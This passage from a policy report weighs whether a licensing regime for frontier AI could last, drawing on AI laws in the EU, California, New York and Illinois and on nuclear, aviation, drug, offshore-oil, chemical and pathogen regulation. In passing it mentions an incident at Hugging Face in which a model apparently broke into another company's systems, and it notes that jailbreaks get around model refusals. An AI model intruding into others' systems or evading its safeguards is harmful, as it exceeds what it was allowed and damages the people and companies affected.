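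The best-known retreat concerned other parts of the Act. It classes AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education as high-risk, and companies were to meet strict requirements for most of these systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the main date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

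Companies lobbying for more time had a practical complaint because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards. A permit law that depended on cyber and biological tests would face the same complaint. If the tests were not ready by the deadline, legislators could postpone it without having to defend weaker safeguards, and they could postpone the next deadline just as easily.

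The same amendment made the Act stricter in one respect by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people. Wilson's theory would have predicted both this ban and the later compliance deadline for hiring software, because the apps' victims are easy to identify and the public was angry on their behalf, while few voters could name anyone harmed by the later deadline.

The Act has also gone through a change of government, though a far smaller one than the change from Biden to Trump. EU member states gave it final approval in May 2024, weeks before elections to the European Parliament. The new Commission, led by the same president as the last, took office that December and proposed the delay a year later.

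### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires less of developers than either Chinese or European rules. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot block a model's release.

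SB 53 replaced a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from the industry, then signed SB 53 exactly a year later. New York's legislature passed a comparable ban on unsafe releases in the RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act in return for amendments that dropped the ban and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

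What remains of New York's RAISE Act is in some ways stronger than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both the RAISE Act and SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, give developers 72 hours to report an incident and require the largest ones to keep a current filing with the state. The Illinois bill adds outside audits. None of the three requires a regulator's approval before a release.

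*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by a team at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews California's SB 53 a year after its passage. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the state the means to check them. The team value the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. California still has to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The team also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

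The events of 2026 seem to support the second recommendation. Axios reports that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. This is probably because most of their definitions count an incident only if it causes death, injury or loss of property. If a model breaks into another company's systems and injures nobody, the incident may therefore go unreported, even though it would give regulators an important warning.

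Carnegie's judgement is informed but not entirely detached. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. So few people understand frontier AI policy that the same ones may write the rules, apply them and work for the companies they cover. A permit agency would hire from this group too, which would bring it expertise but also give the industry an obvious way to capture it.

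Congress is the greatest threat to the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. A year later, the draft Great American AI Act proposed a new ban, this time for three years and aimed at state laws on model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it would affect the California, New York and Illinois measures most.

### What the regimes have survived

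| | Who decides on a release | Enforced so far | Loosened so far | Tests of durability faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, informal system | Developer, unless Commerce or the White House steps in | Two models withdrawn for up to 18 days, one launch limited | Review period cut from 90 to 30 days before signing | Industry pressure and an accident |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Filing before launch, and action against thousands of products | Research exempted, and draft fines dropped | Industry pressure |
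| European Union | Developer, supervised by the Commission | Duties for large models since August 2025, with fines possible a year later | High-risk duties postponed | Industry pressure and a mild change of government |
| California | Developer | Publication and reporting duties since January 2026 | Ban on unsafe releases vetoed in 2024 | Industry pressure and an accident |

In all four places, developers won important concessions before the rules took effect, as Moe's theory would predict. A permit's supporters should therefore scrutinize the final draft most closely. A regime weakened before it takes effect may survive for years because nobody has much reason to attack it.

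The accident at Hugging Face was a mild test of these regimes. Nobody died, and neither the American framework nor California's law had approved the models involved, so no regulator had to defend a bad decision. The regimes also haven't gone through a long quiet period, because new models and incidents have kept AI in the news.

Only China's system has lasted three years, and California's has not yet completed one. Survival over so short a period is weak evidence that a law will last. Suppose one law has a 2 per cent chance of being gutted by legislators each year and another has a 10 per cent chance. The first has a 94 per cent chance of lasting three years and the second 73 per cent, so surviving that long barely helps to tell them apart. Their chances of lasting twenty years are 67 and 12 per cent.

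Failures are more informative, because a single one shows that a weakness exists. Biden's reporting rule ended with a change of president, and Europe's high-risk rules missed their deadline because the standards were late. More evidence will come when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, when the postponed European duties fall due that December, and when the American system goes through its first change of president in January 2029.

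## Licensing that lasted in nuclear power, aviation, medicines and offshore oil

AI rules are too new to show whether a permit can last for decades, but licensing for reactors, aircraft, medicines and oil platforms has lasted that long.

| | Nuclear power (US) | Aviation (US) | Medicines (US) | Offshore oil (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval system began | 1954 | 1926 | 1938 | 1992 |
| Main reason | The government wanted a civilian nuclear industry | The industry wanted federal safety standards to help it grow | An untested medicine killed more than 100 people | A platform fire killed 167 people |
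| What the company has to show | The plant poses no undue risk to the public | The design meets safety standards and each aircraft matches it | The drug is safe and, since 1962, effective | It has identified the major hazards and controls them |
| Who pays the regulator | Mostly licence holders, since 1990 | Mostly passengers, through taxes on flying | Companies and taxpayers, about half each | Operators pay for the review of their cases |

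Nuclear and aviation licensing began without a disaster to prompt it, because people who wanted those industries to grow thought licensing would help. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to introduce an AI permit before a catastrophe. But a regulator that is supposed to help an industry may be reluctant to refuse it anything.

### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made nuclear weapons, to encourage commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Two years later a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an unusually advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, recount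 that the AEC's chairman had meanwhile told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction three to one. They added the word "conditional" to the permit, meaning the group had to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor.

A conditional permit is reasonable when nobody can answer every question in advance. But once Fermi 1's owners had built the reactor, refusing them an operating licence would have been very expensive. A permit for an AI training run would put the regulator in a similar position when the developer sought permission to release the model. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) notes that two of Fermi 1's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped.

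In the 1960s licensing and inspection work at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) grew sixfold while the agency's staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. By then utilities thought the AEC was too slow, and its critics thought it was too lenient. Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and safety, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its safety work to the newly created NRC.

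The NRC had been running for four years when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The operators misread what was happening, and about half the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and later studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. Still, a commission appointed by President Carter accused parts of the NRC of keeping the AEC's promotional attitude. The NRC stopped granting operating licences until February 1980, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and tightened the training of operators. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

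The licensing system survived the accident, but the market for new reactors did not recover for decades. Utilities had already stopped ordering reactors in 1978. The NRC granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years from August 1980, but most had received their construction permits in the mid-1970s. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first unit took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took thirteen.

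Opponents of an AI permit could fairly point to those thirteen years, though licensing was only one cause of the collapse. Longstreth and colleagues also blame slower growth in electricity demand, rising labour costs and difficulty raising money. The NRC survived both the collapse and attempts to dismantle the agency in the early 1980s, which a history by the NRC (2025) describes. It still had dozens of reactors to inspect, each with a licence that ran for decades. An AI permit agency could not count on such long-term work, because customers may abandon a model within a year or two. If developers stopped applying for permits, the agency would soon have little left to oversee.

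### Capped liability and the industry's own inspectors

Reactor builders also wanted protection from lawsuits. In the 1950s private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get but too little for a severe accident. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, added $500 million in government cover, a figure Senator Clinton Anderson chose rather arbitrarily.

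Anderson used the same bill to give the advisory committee a permanent legal basis, make its reports on licence applications public and require public hearings. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. Supporters of an AI permit could try the same trade, since developers might accept inspections and disclosure in return for a cap on their liability.

Reactor owners now insure each other. Each buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, they all pay extra premiums into a shared pool. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total available at more than $16 billion. An owner pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so 95 reactors would bring in about $2.3 billion a year and the pool would take more than six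 years to fill. No accident has yet cost more than the private insurance covers. If damage exceeded the total available, Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities understood that one badly run plant could ruin them all, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. GAO wrote in 1991 that INPO was meant to promote standards above the legal minimum, not to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Slides from CSIS, a think tank, describe INPO's confidential reports, its ratings that affect insurance premiums, and pressure that can lead to a shutdown. Some members resisted INPO during its first five years. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, credits pooled liability with making the utilities take inspection seriously, and says a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance.

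American reactors ran just over 60 per cent of the time in the 1980s and more than 90 per cent by about 2000. The NRC also changed its oversight during those years, so the improvement doesn't show how much INPO contributed. Still, the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought well enough of INPO to consider it as a model for drilling companies, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal (2010)).

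Pooled liability could give AI developers a similar reason to watch each other. If five companies shared a $16 billion pool equally, each would risk losing $3.2 billion through another's carelessness. But AI developers compete directly, whereas most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories and could discuss their mistakes without losing customers to each other. Victims would also have to show that a member's model had helped the attacker, which could be impossible after an epidemic. And a capped pool would give developers no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap, though that damage could reach trillions of dollars in an epidemic.

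### Pressure to speed up nuclear licensing

By the 1990s utilities complained that NRC inspectors demanded more than the rules required. In a study they commissioned in 1994, 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not going along with an NRC request. In 1997 the GAO made the opposite complaint, that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its methods.

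The NRC suspended its oversight programme and spent two years building a new one, which it tested at eight reactors. Since 2000 it has responded to faults according to how much they matter for safety. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, praised the change. Domenici's threat therefore seems to have led to better regulation, though a threat of that size could also have frightened the agency into dropping useful rules.

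In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. It told the NRC to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily and to lower its fees for developers of advanced reactors. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and set deadlines for decisions. His administration also fired an NRC commissioner. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described it as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

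The first final rules mostly change procedures. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most contested hearings should now take about a year, rather than the several years they often took, but the standards for a licence stay the same. Under another rule, applicants can reuse test data from government demonstration reactors but must still prove that their own design complies (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).

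A November rule limits the advisory committee's reviews to novel or safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The AEC had overridden this same committee's doubts about Fermi 1. Longstreth and colleagues support the narrower role because the committee has spent time on familiar designs that didn't need it. An AI regulator might save less time this way, since a new frontier model usually has abilities that nobody has reviewed.

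The early results look good, but they measure only speed. The NRC finished the technical review of the construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in 18 months, nine months early. It may take decades to find out whether the reviewers missed anything. Even Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation promotes energy innovation, warn that too much restructuring could damage public confidence in the NRC.

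The NRC is still slow to write new rules. A law that took effect in early 2019 required it to create a licensing route suited to all kinds of reactor, and it published the final rule in March 2026. If an AI agency took seven years to write its rules, the models they were meant to cover would no longer be in use.

### Aviation

Aircraft makers and airlines helped bring about their own regulation. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying could not reach its full commercial potential without federal safety standards, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two years later Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

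An aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA to approve the design, approve production, and certify each finished aircraft. The FAA lacks the staff to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but they may hesitate to delay their employer's product.

Boeing fitted its 737 MAX with software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did, which embarrassed the FAA because other countries had been used to accepting its approval.

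The FAA kept the MAX on the ground for twenty months and took over the final check of each new aircraft. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, bars them from pressuring employees who act for the FAA, and requires the FAA to approve those employees individually. But Congress kept the delegation system, because the FAA would have needed far more engineers to do all the work itself.

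The same law required new aircraft types to have a modern system for alerting pilots after December 2022. Boeing's MAX 10 was going to miss that deadline, so Congress exempted it in return for other safety improvements to the MAX fleet. The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, which triggered those requirements (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Even after 346 deaths, a manufacturer could get a safety deadline changed, but it had to accept other safety requirements in exchange.

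Boeing has also regained the right to make the final checks on all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA had alternated weeks making these checks since September 2025 and reached similar findings. The FAA has also been raising the limit on MAX production, which it set at 38 a month after a panel flew off one of the aircraft in January 2024. By summer 2026 the limit was 47.

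An AI regulator could copy the weekly turns. It would probably have to let developers run most of their own tests, but it could test some versions of a model itself and withdraw that privilege from a company whose results were too favourable. That penalty would slow the company down without cutting off hospitals and banks that already used its models. However, a company that knows inspectors will compare results has reason to be careful only while the comparison lasts.

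### Medicines

The United States gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a veto over new drugs in 1938 and replaced it with a permit requirement in 1962. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial medicine in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture for safety, and more than 100 people died. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. They could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

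In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She found the evidence incomplete and asked for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period after which the drug would have been approved automatically. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey had kept it from general sale in the United States, but the system had clearly depended on one official's persistence.

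In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs and required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and doubtful claims since 1959, but his bill had stalled until the thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass part of it. Supporters of an AI permit would benefit from having a carefully drafted bill ready for a similar emergency.

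Proving that a drug works takes time, and by the late 1980s drug companies and people with AIDS were complaining about the wait. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees and the FDA promises to meet targets for review speed. Congress has renewed the arrangement six times, each time with bipartisan support, according to the industry group BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 and that the FDA's various fees supply about half of its budget.

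The fees paid for more reviewers, and typical review times fell from about two years to about one. But the deadlines may have made some decisions worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA researchers disputed the analysis. Slow decisions can also kill people, so a regulator cannot prevent all harm by always taking longer.

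The FDA's authority to collect these fees expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it (FDA, *PDUFA VIII*). The agency and the industry needed 127 negotiating sessions to agree on terms for the next five years (Orelli, *BIO 2026*, 2026). The FDA had wanted to charge companies an extra $10 million if they ran their first human trials abroad, but the industry got this replaced with a $2 million discount for running them in the United States (BioCentury, *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy*, 2026). Companies also questioned why the FDA had spent more of their fees on payroll in a year of staff cuts (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026).

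Consumer groups met separately with the FDA. At their sixth meeting, in April 2026, the FDA (2026) gave them an overview of an agreement it had already negotiated, and they raised concerns about transparency and researchers' access to data. The fee system therefore gives companies a strong reason to keep the FDA well funded and a regular opportunity to bargain over how it works, which is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. But the FDA still refuses drugs, and companies cannot bargain away the legal requirement for evidence without a vote in Congress.

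### Offshore oil

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, pipelines from other platforms fed the fire, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted them all. It moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Congress had likewise separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1974.

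Before regulations introduced in 1992, British inspectors mostly checked offshore platforms against detailed rules. Since then, the operator has had to write a safety case that identifies the major hazards and explains how it controls them. The operator may not run the platform unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts the case. Supporters argue that having to write the case makes companies think about what could go wrong instead of focusing on the rules.

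Serious leaks of oil and gas fell in the following decades, and no fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed anywhere near as many people as Piper Alpha. But operators also fitted emergency valves to pipelines and made other improvements after the disaster, so safety cases may be only part of the reason. The absence of another such disaster is weak evidence by itself. If accidents on that scale would otherwise have happened once every 25 years on average, there would be about a 27 per cent chance of going 33 years without one.

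*Safety cases for frontier AI* found little empirical evidence from other industries that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. It also cites critics who say that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review concluded that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer that had released several models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

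Britain has loosened its offshore system slightly. Operators originally had to resubmit the whole safety case every three years, but since 2005 they have had to review it themselves at least every five. The basic requirement has survived changes of government in 1997, 2010 and 2024, though each new majority could have repealed it. After Deepwater Horizon, the European Union adopted similar rules for its waters. The safety case probably lasted partly because operators could change their methods without asking Parliament for a new law.

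### Whether AI has the same supports

All four systems are based on statute. Trump could order the NRC to revise its regulations and hurry its decisions, but he could not abolish the reactor licence by executive order. An AI permit created by Congress would have the same protection, which the informal system of 2026 lacks.

But a detailed licence can slow routine changes. The NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia under a combined permit for construction and operation. The builders later needed 180 small design changes, and each required an NRC amendment. A developer may change a frontier model or its filters many times in a year. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers get advance approval for a described set of later changes. It had approved more than 800 AI medical devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*.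 But a device that looks for tumours does one task, and testers can compare its answers with known diagnoses. Nobody could list in advance all the ways an update might change a general-purpose model.

Fees could give an AI agency steadier money than CAISI has. If five developers each released two models a year and paid the FDA's $4.3 million fee for each release, they would raise $43 million, more than four times CAISI's annual budget. But each company would supply a fifth of that income, so losing one would reduce the agency's funding far more than losing one drug company reduces the FDA's. A yearly charge based on revenue would protect the agency's income when there were few releases, much as fees from operating reactors kept the NRC funded when nobody was ordering new ones.

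Passengers and patients are the people who die when an aviation or medicines regulator makes a mistake, so they avoid products it has not approved. Customers would have less reason to insist on an AI permit, because most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have been using the model. They might even prefer weaker safeguards, since filters sometimes block legitimate work. Nuclear power had a similar problem, because an accident would mainly harm people who lived near the plant, whether or not they bought its electricity. Its licensing had to rely on the law and shared liability instead of pressure from customers. An AI permit would also have to rely on the law, unless insurers and large buyers came to insist on it.

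These regulators also had time to train experts. Knowledge of how steel behaves in a reactor stays useful for a whole career, but skill at testing AI models may be outdated within a year, so a permit agency would have to keep retraining its staff. CAISI has struggled even to keep a director, whereas NRC employees rated their agency the best place to work in the federal government from 2009 to 2011, when its staff was growing to handle an expected wave of new reactors.

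### Copies and deliberate attackers

The four regulators can usually find what they have licensed. The FAA can ground an aircraft type, the FDA can ask pharmacies to return a drug, and a reactor stays at its site. If a regulator suspends an AI model, though, copies that other people have downloaded or stolen may still exist.

Most of the disasters in these industries were also accidents. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a valve will fail, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest part of the safety system. The closest match to AI is the protection of nuclear material. After a wave of terrorism in the early 1970s, the AEC and then the NRC strengthened the rules against sabotage of plants and theft of fuel. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes comparable defences for frontier models, including isolation from outside networks and protection against theft.

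Those defences would not help against a criminal who uses a model through an ordinary account. The opioid painkiller OxyContin shows how users can get around a safeguard built into a product. In 1995 the FDA approved it in slow-release tablets, with a label stating that slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. Users found that they could crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once. The manufacturer did not sell a version that was hard to crush until 2010, and some users then switched to heroin. A jailbreak similarly gets around a model's refusals, and an attacker whose jailbreak stops working can switch to an open-weight model. The FDA's authority survived the opioid epidemic, which suggests that a permit system can last even if it fails to prevent misuse.

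Rules that guard against attacks may also be harder to defend when no attacks occur. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large aircraft crash. The requirement will lapse in April 2027 unless the NRC extends it (Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026)). No one has flown an airliner into an American reactor in those 25 years, which could mean that the rule is unnecessary or only that attackers chose other targets.

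### What four survivors cannot prove

Writers on AI often draw lessons from these industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed such work and found that studies of domestic safety rules were quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. But these frameworks look proven partly because researchers choose ones that have survived.

Studying only the licensing systems that lasted can make a common feature look like a cause of their survival. Suppose governments had set up 100 systems, 90 by statute and 10 by decree, and one in ten of each kind lasted. Nine of the ten survivors would have a statute, even though systems set up by statute were no more likely to last than those set up by decree.

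Some of the supports also arrived too late to explain why the systems survived their early years. The FDA had been reviewing new drugs for 54 years before Congress let it charge user fees, and utilities founded INPO 25 years after the law that allowed them to build reactors. Fees and self-inspection may have strengthened these systems later. To find out how much a statute, steady funding, willing customers or expert staff matter, researchers would also need cases where a regulator had these supports and its rules still collapsed.

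## Hazard rules that lapsed or never won consent

Licensing lasted in nuclear power, aviation, medicines and offshore oil, but rules for some other dangerous activities did not. In July 2023 the United States lost its main programme for keeping terrorists away from industrial chemicals, though almost every member of the House had voted to renew it. American presidents have repeatedly replaced the rules for research on dangerous pathogens. In Europe the law on genetically modified (GM) crops stayed in force, but for more than five years nobody could get a new crop approved under it.

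### Chemical plants

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for plants whose chemicals terrorists could steal or release. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards began in 2007. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) reports that about 45,000 American sites handled hazardous chemicals in 2023, and that the department classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Each of these had to write a plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, computer systems and staff checks. Inspectors visited about every two years and could order corrections. An AI permit based on safety cases would work similarly.

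Congress first authorised the programme for only three years, then kept extending it. On 26 July 2023, the day before the latest extension ran out, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass a two-year renewal by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul offered to agree if the Senate also passed his bill to assess new proposals for duplication. Peters refused to attach an unrelated bill, and Paul blocked the renewal (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2023). The House had passed the renewal by 409 votes to 1 (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023).

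Paul argued that companies would protect valuable plants anyway, that the rules kept small competitors out, and that other federal programmes already did the same work. The last point was partly true. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021), an earlier report with the same title, found that at least 550 of the 3,300 sites then covered, or 16 per cent, also came under other federal programmes. Most sites had no known overlap. Large companies such as Dow and BASF supported renewal, as Stigler would expect, but so did trade groups that represent small ones.

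Congress missed the deadline because one senator objected, but that doesn't explain why the programme was still closed in September 2026. The Senate could have passed a renewal through its ordinary procedure, but that takes days of debate, and its leaders wanted the time for other business. The trade publication 3E reported that Representative Laurel Lee, with industry support, tried to revive the programme through an amendment to a defence bill. In January 2025 Paul became chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the programme.

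Inspectors had been making about 160 visits a month and finding security gaps on more than a third of them, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. At that rate, they would have made about 6,400 visits from August 2023 to November 2026 and found gaps on more than 2,100. The actual number of visits that found gaps would probably have been lower, because inspectors return to the same plants and owners fix some of the faults.

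The programme had also checked about 500,000 workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches, all people who had or were seeking access to dangerous chemicals. The checks cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. Being on the list shows only that someone is under suspicion, so we cannot tell from the matches whether the programme prevented an attack, although they are an unusually concrete result and may seem a good reason to keep checking.

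Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" when the standards lapsed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, but the six companies that GAO interviewed, along with three trade associations, named the loss of watchlist checks as their biggest problem, since companies cannot search the list themselves. It is hard to establish whether plants are less safe, because the department has not assessed the effects of the lapse and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could use. Its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, so a revived programme would have to hire and train many of its experts again. The department rejected GAO's recommendation to offer voluntary checks, citing privacy, legal and resource concerns.

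The programme lapsed at a time when its supporters had no recent attack to point to. The companies wanted it but could operate without it.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to learn how a natural strain might change. Critics of this "gain-of-function" research fear that an enhanced pathogen could escape. The American rules on this research have mostly been conditions on federal grants, which a president can change without Congress.

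| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Obama | Paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | Trump | Lifted the pause and required a departmental review of the riskiest proposals |
| May 2024 | Biden | Issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | Trump | Suspended the riskiest research and ordered a new policy |
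| July 2026 | Trump | Banned federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research |

The 2014 pause followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The 2017 review framework drew on guidance that the Obama administration had published days before it left office, so there was some continuity between presidents. There was no such continuity in May 2025, when Trump signed an order the day before Biden's policy was due to take effect. The order called for a replacement within 120 days, but the government took more than 14 months. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, told institutions how to terminate or suspend the affected research, according to its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

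The U.S. Government's new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids funding for work with a substantial risk of results such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review work that might have such a result, which should normally take no more than 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) describes a move from a limited list of pathogens to judging the consequences of each project. That could catch dangers missing from the list, but a laboratory may not know in advance how officials will judge its work. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules worry about the vague wording, according to SEJ's *New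 U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

These rules did not survive changes of government, and they were tightened as well as loosened. Trump lifted a pause in his first term and imposed a ban in his second, after the Covid-19 pandemic and the suspicion that it began in a laboratory had changed the politics. A scientist planning a five-year study could not count on the rules staying either loose or strict. The new policy also calls for a review at least every four years, which gives every future president an occasion to rewrite it.

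Funding conditions also do not bind laboratories without federal money, which are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. By the policy's own account, only a new statute could stop such research at every American institution. An AI permit could not rest on research grants, because the leading developers raise most of their money elsewhere. The policy also places few restrictions on purely computational work, and the White House will instead set up a group to monitor AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

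The rules for holding dangerous pathogens have been far more stable. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress passed a law in 2002 that requires laboratories to register if they keep any listed "select agent", such as anthrax or Ebola. The FBI checks their staff, and inspectors visit, whether or not the laboratory has federal funding. The programme has lasted through four changes of president, and the 2026 policy leaves it in place unchanged. It also survived the Army's discovery in 2015 that one of its laboratories in Utah had been sending out live anthrax by mistake for about a decade.

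Whether a hazard rule lasts does not depend only on whether it has a statute. The chemical standards had one and still lapsed, while NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources, have lasted nearly 50 years as a condition of funding. Scientists had themselves called for caution at a 1975 conference, local committees did much of the reviewing, and NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience reduced the early fears. For most of that time, no president had much to gain by attacking them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove some requirements for low-risk work.

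### Genetically modified crops in Europe

A 1990 European directive set out how companies could get approval to sell GM crops. A company applied to one country's regulator, and if other countries objected, the member governments voted. If they could not decide, the European Commission could approve the crop itself, as it did in January 1997 for an insect-resistant maize that most governments had opposed.

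The European Union approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004, when it allowed imports of a sweetcorn. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The Commission still had the power to push applications through but stopped using it, even where its scientific committees had given favourable opinions. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that a moratorium had existed, although no law had announced one, and that it had caused undue delay.

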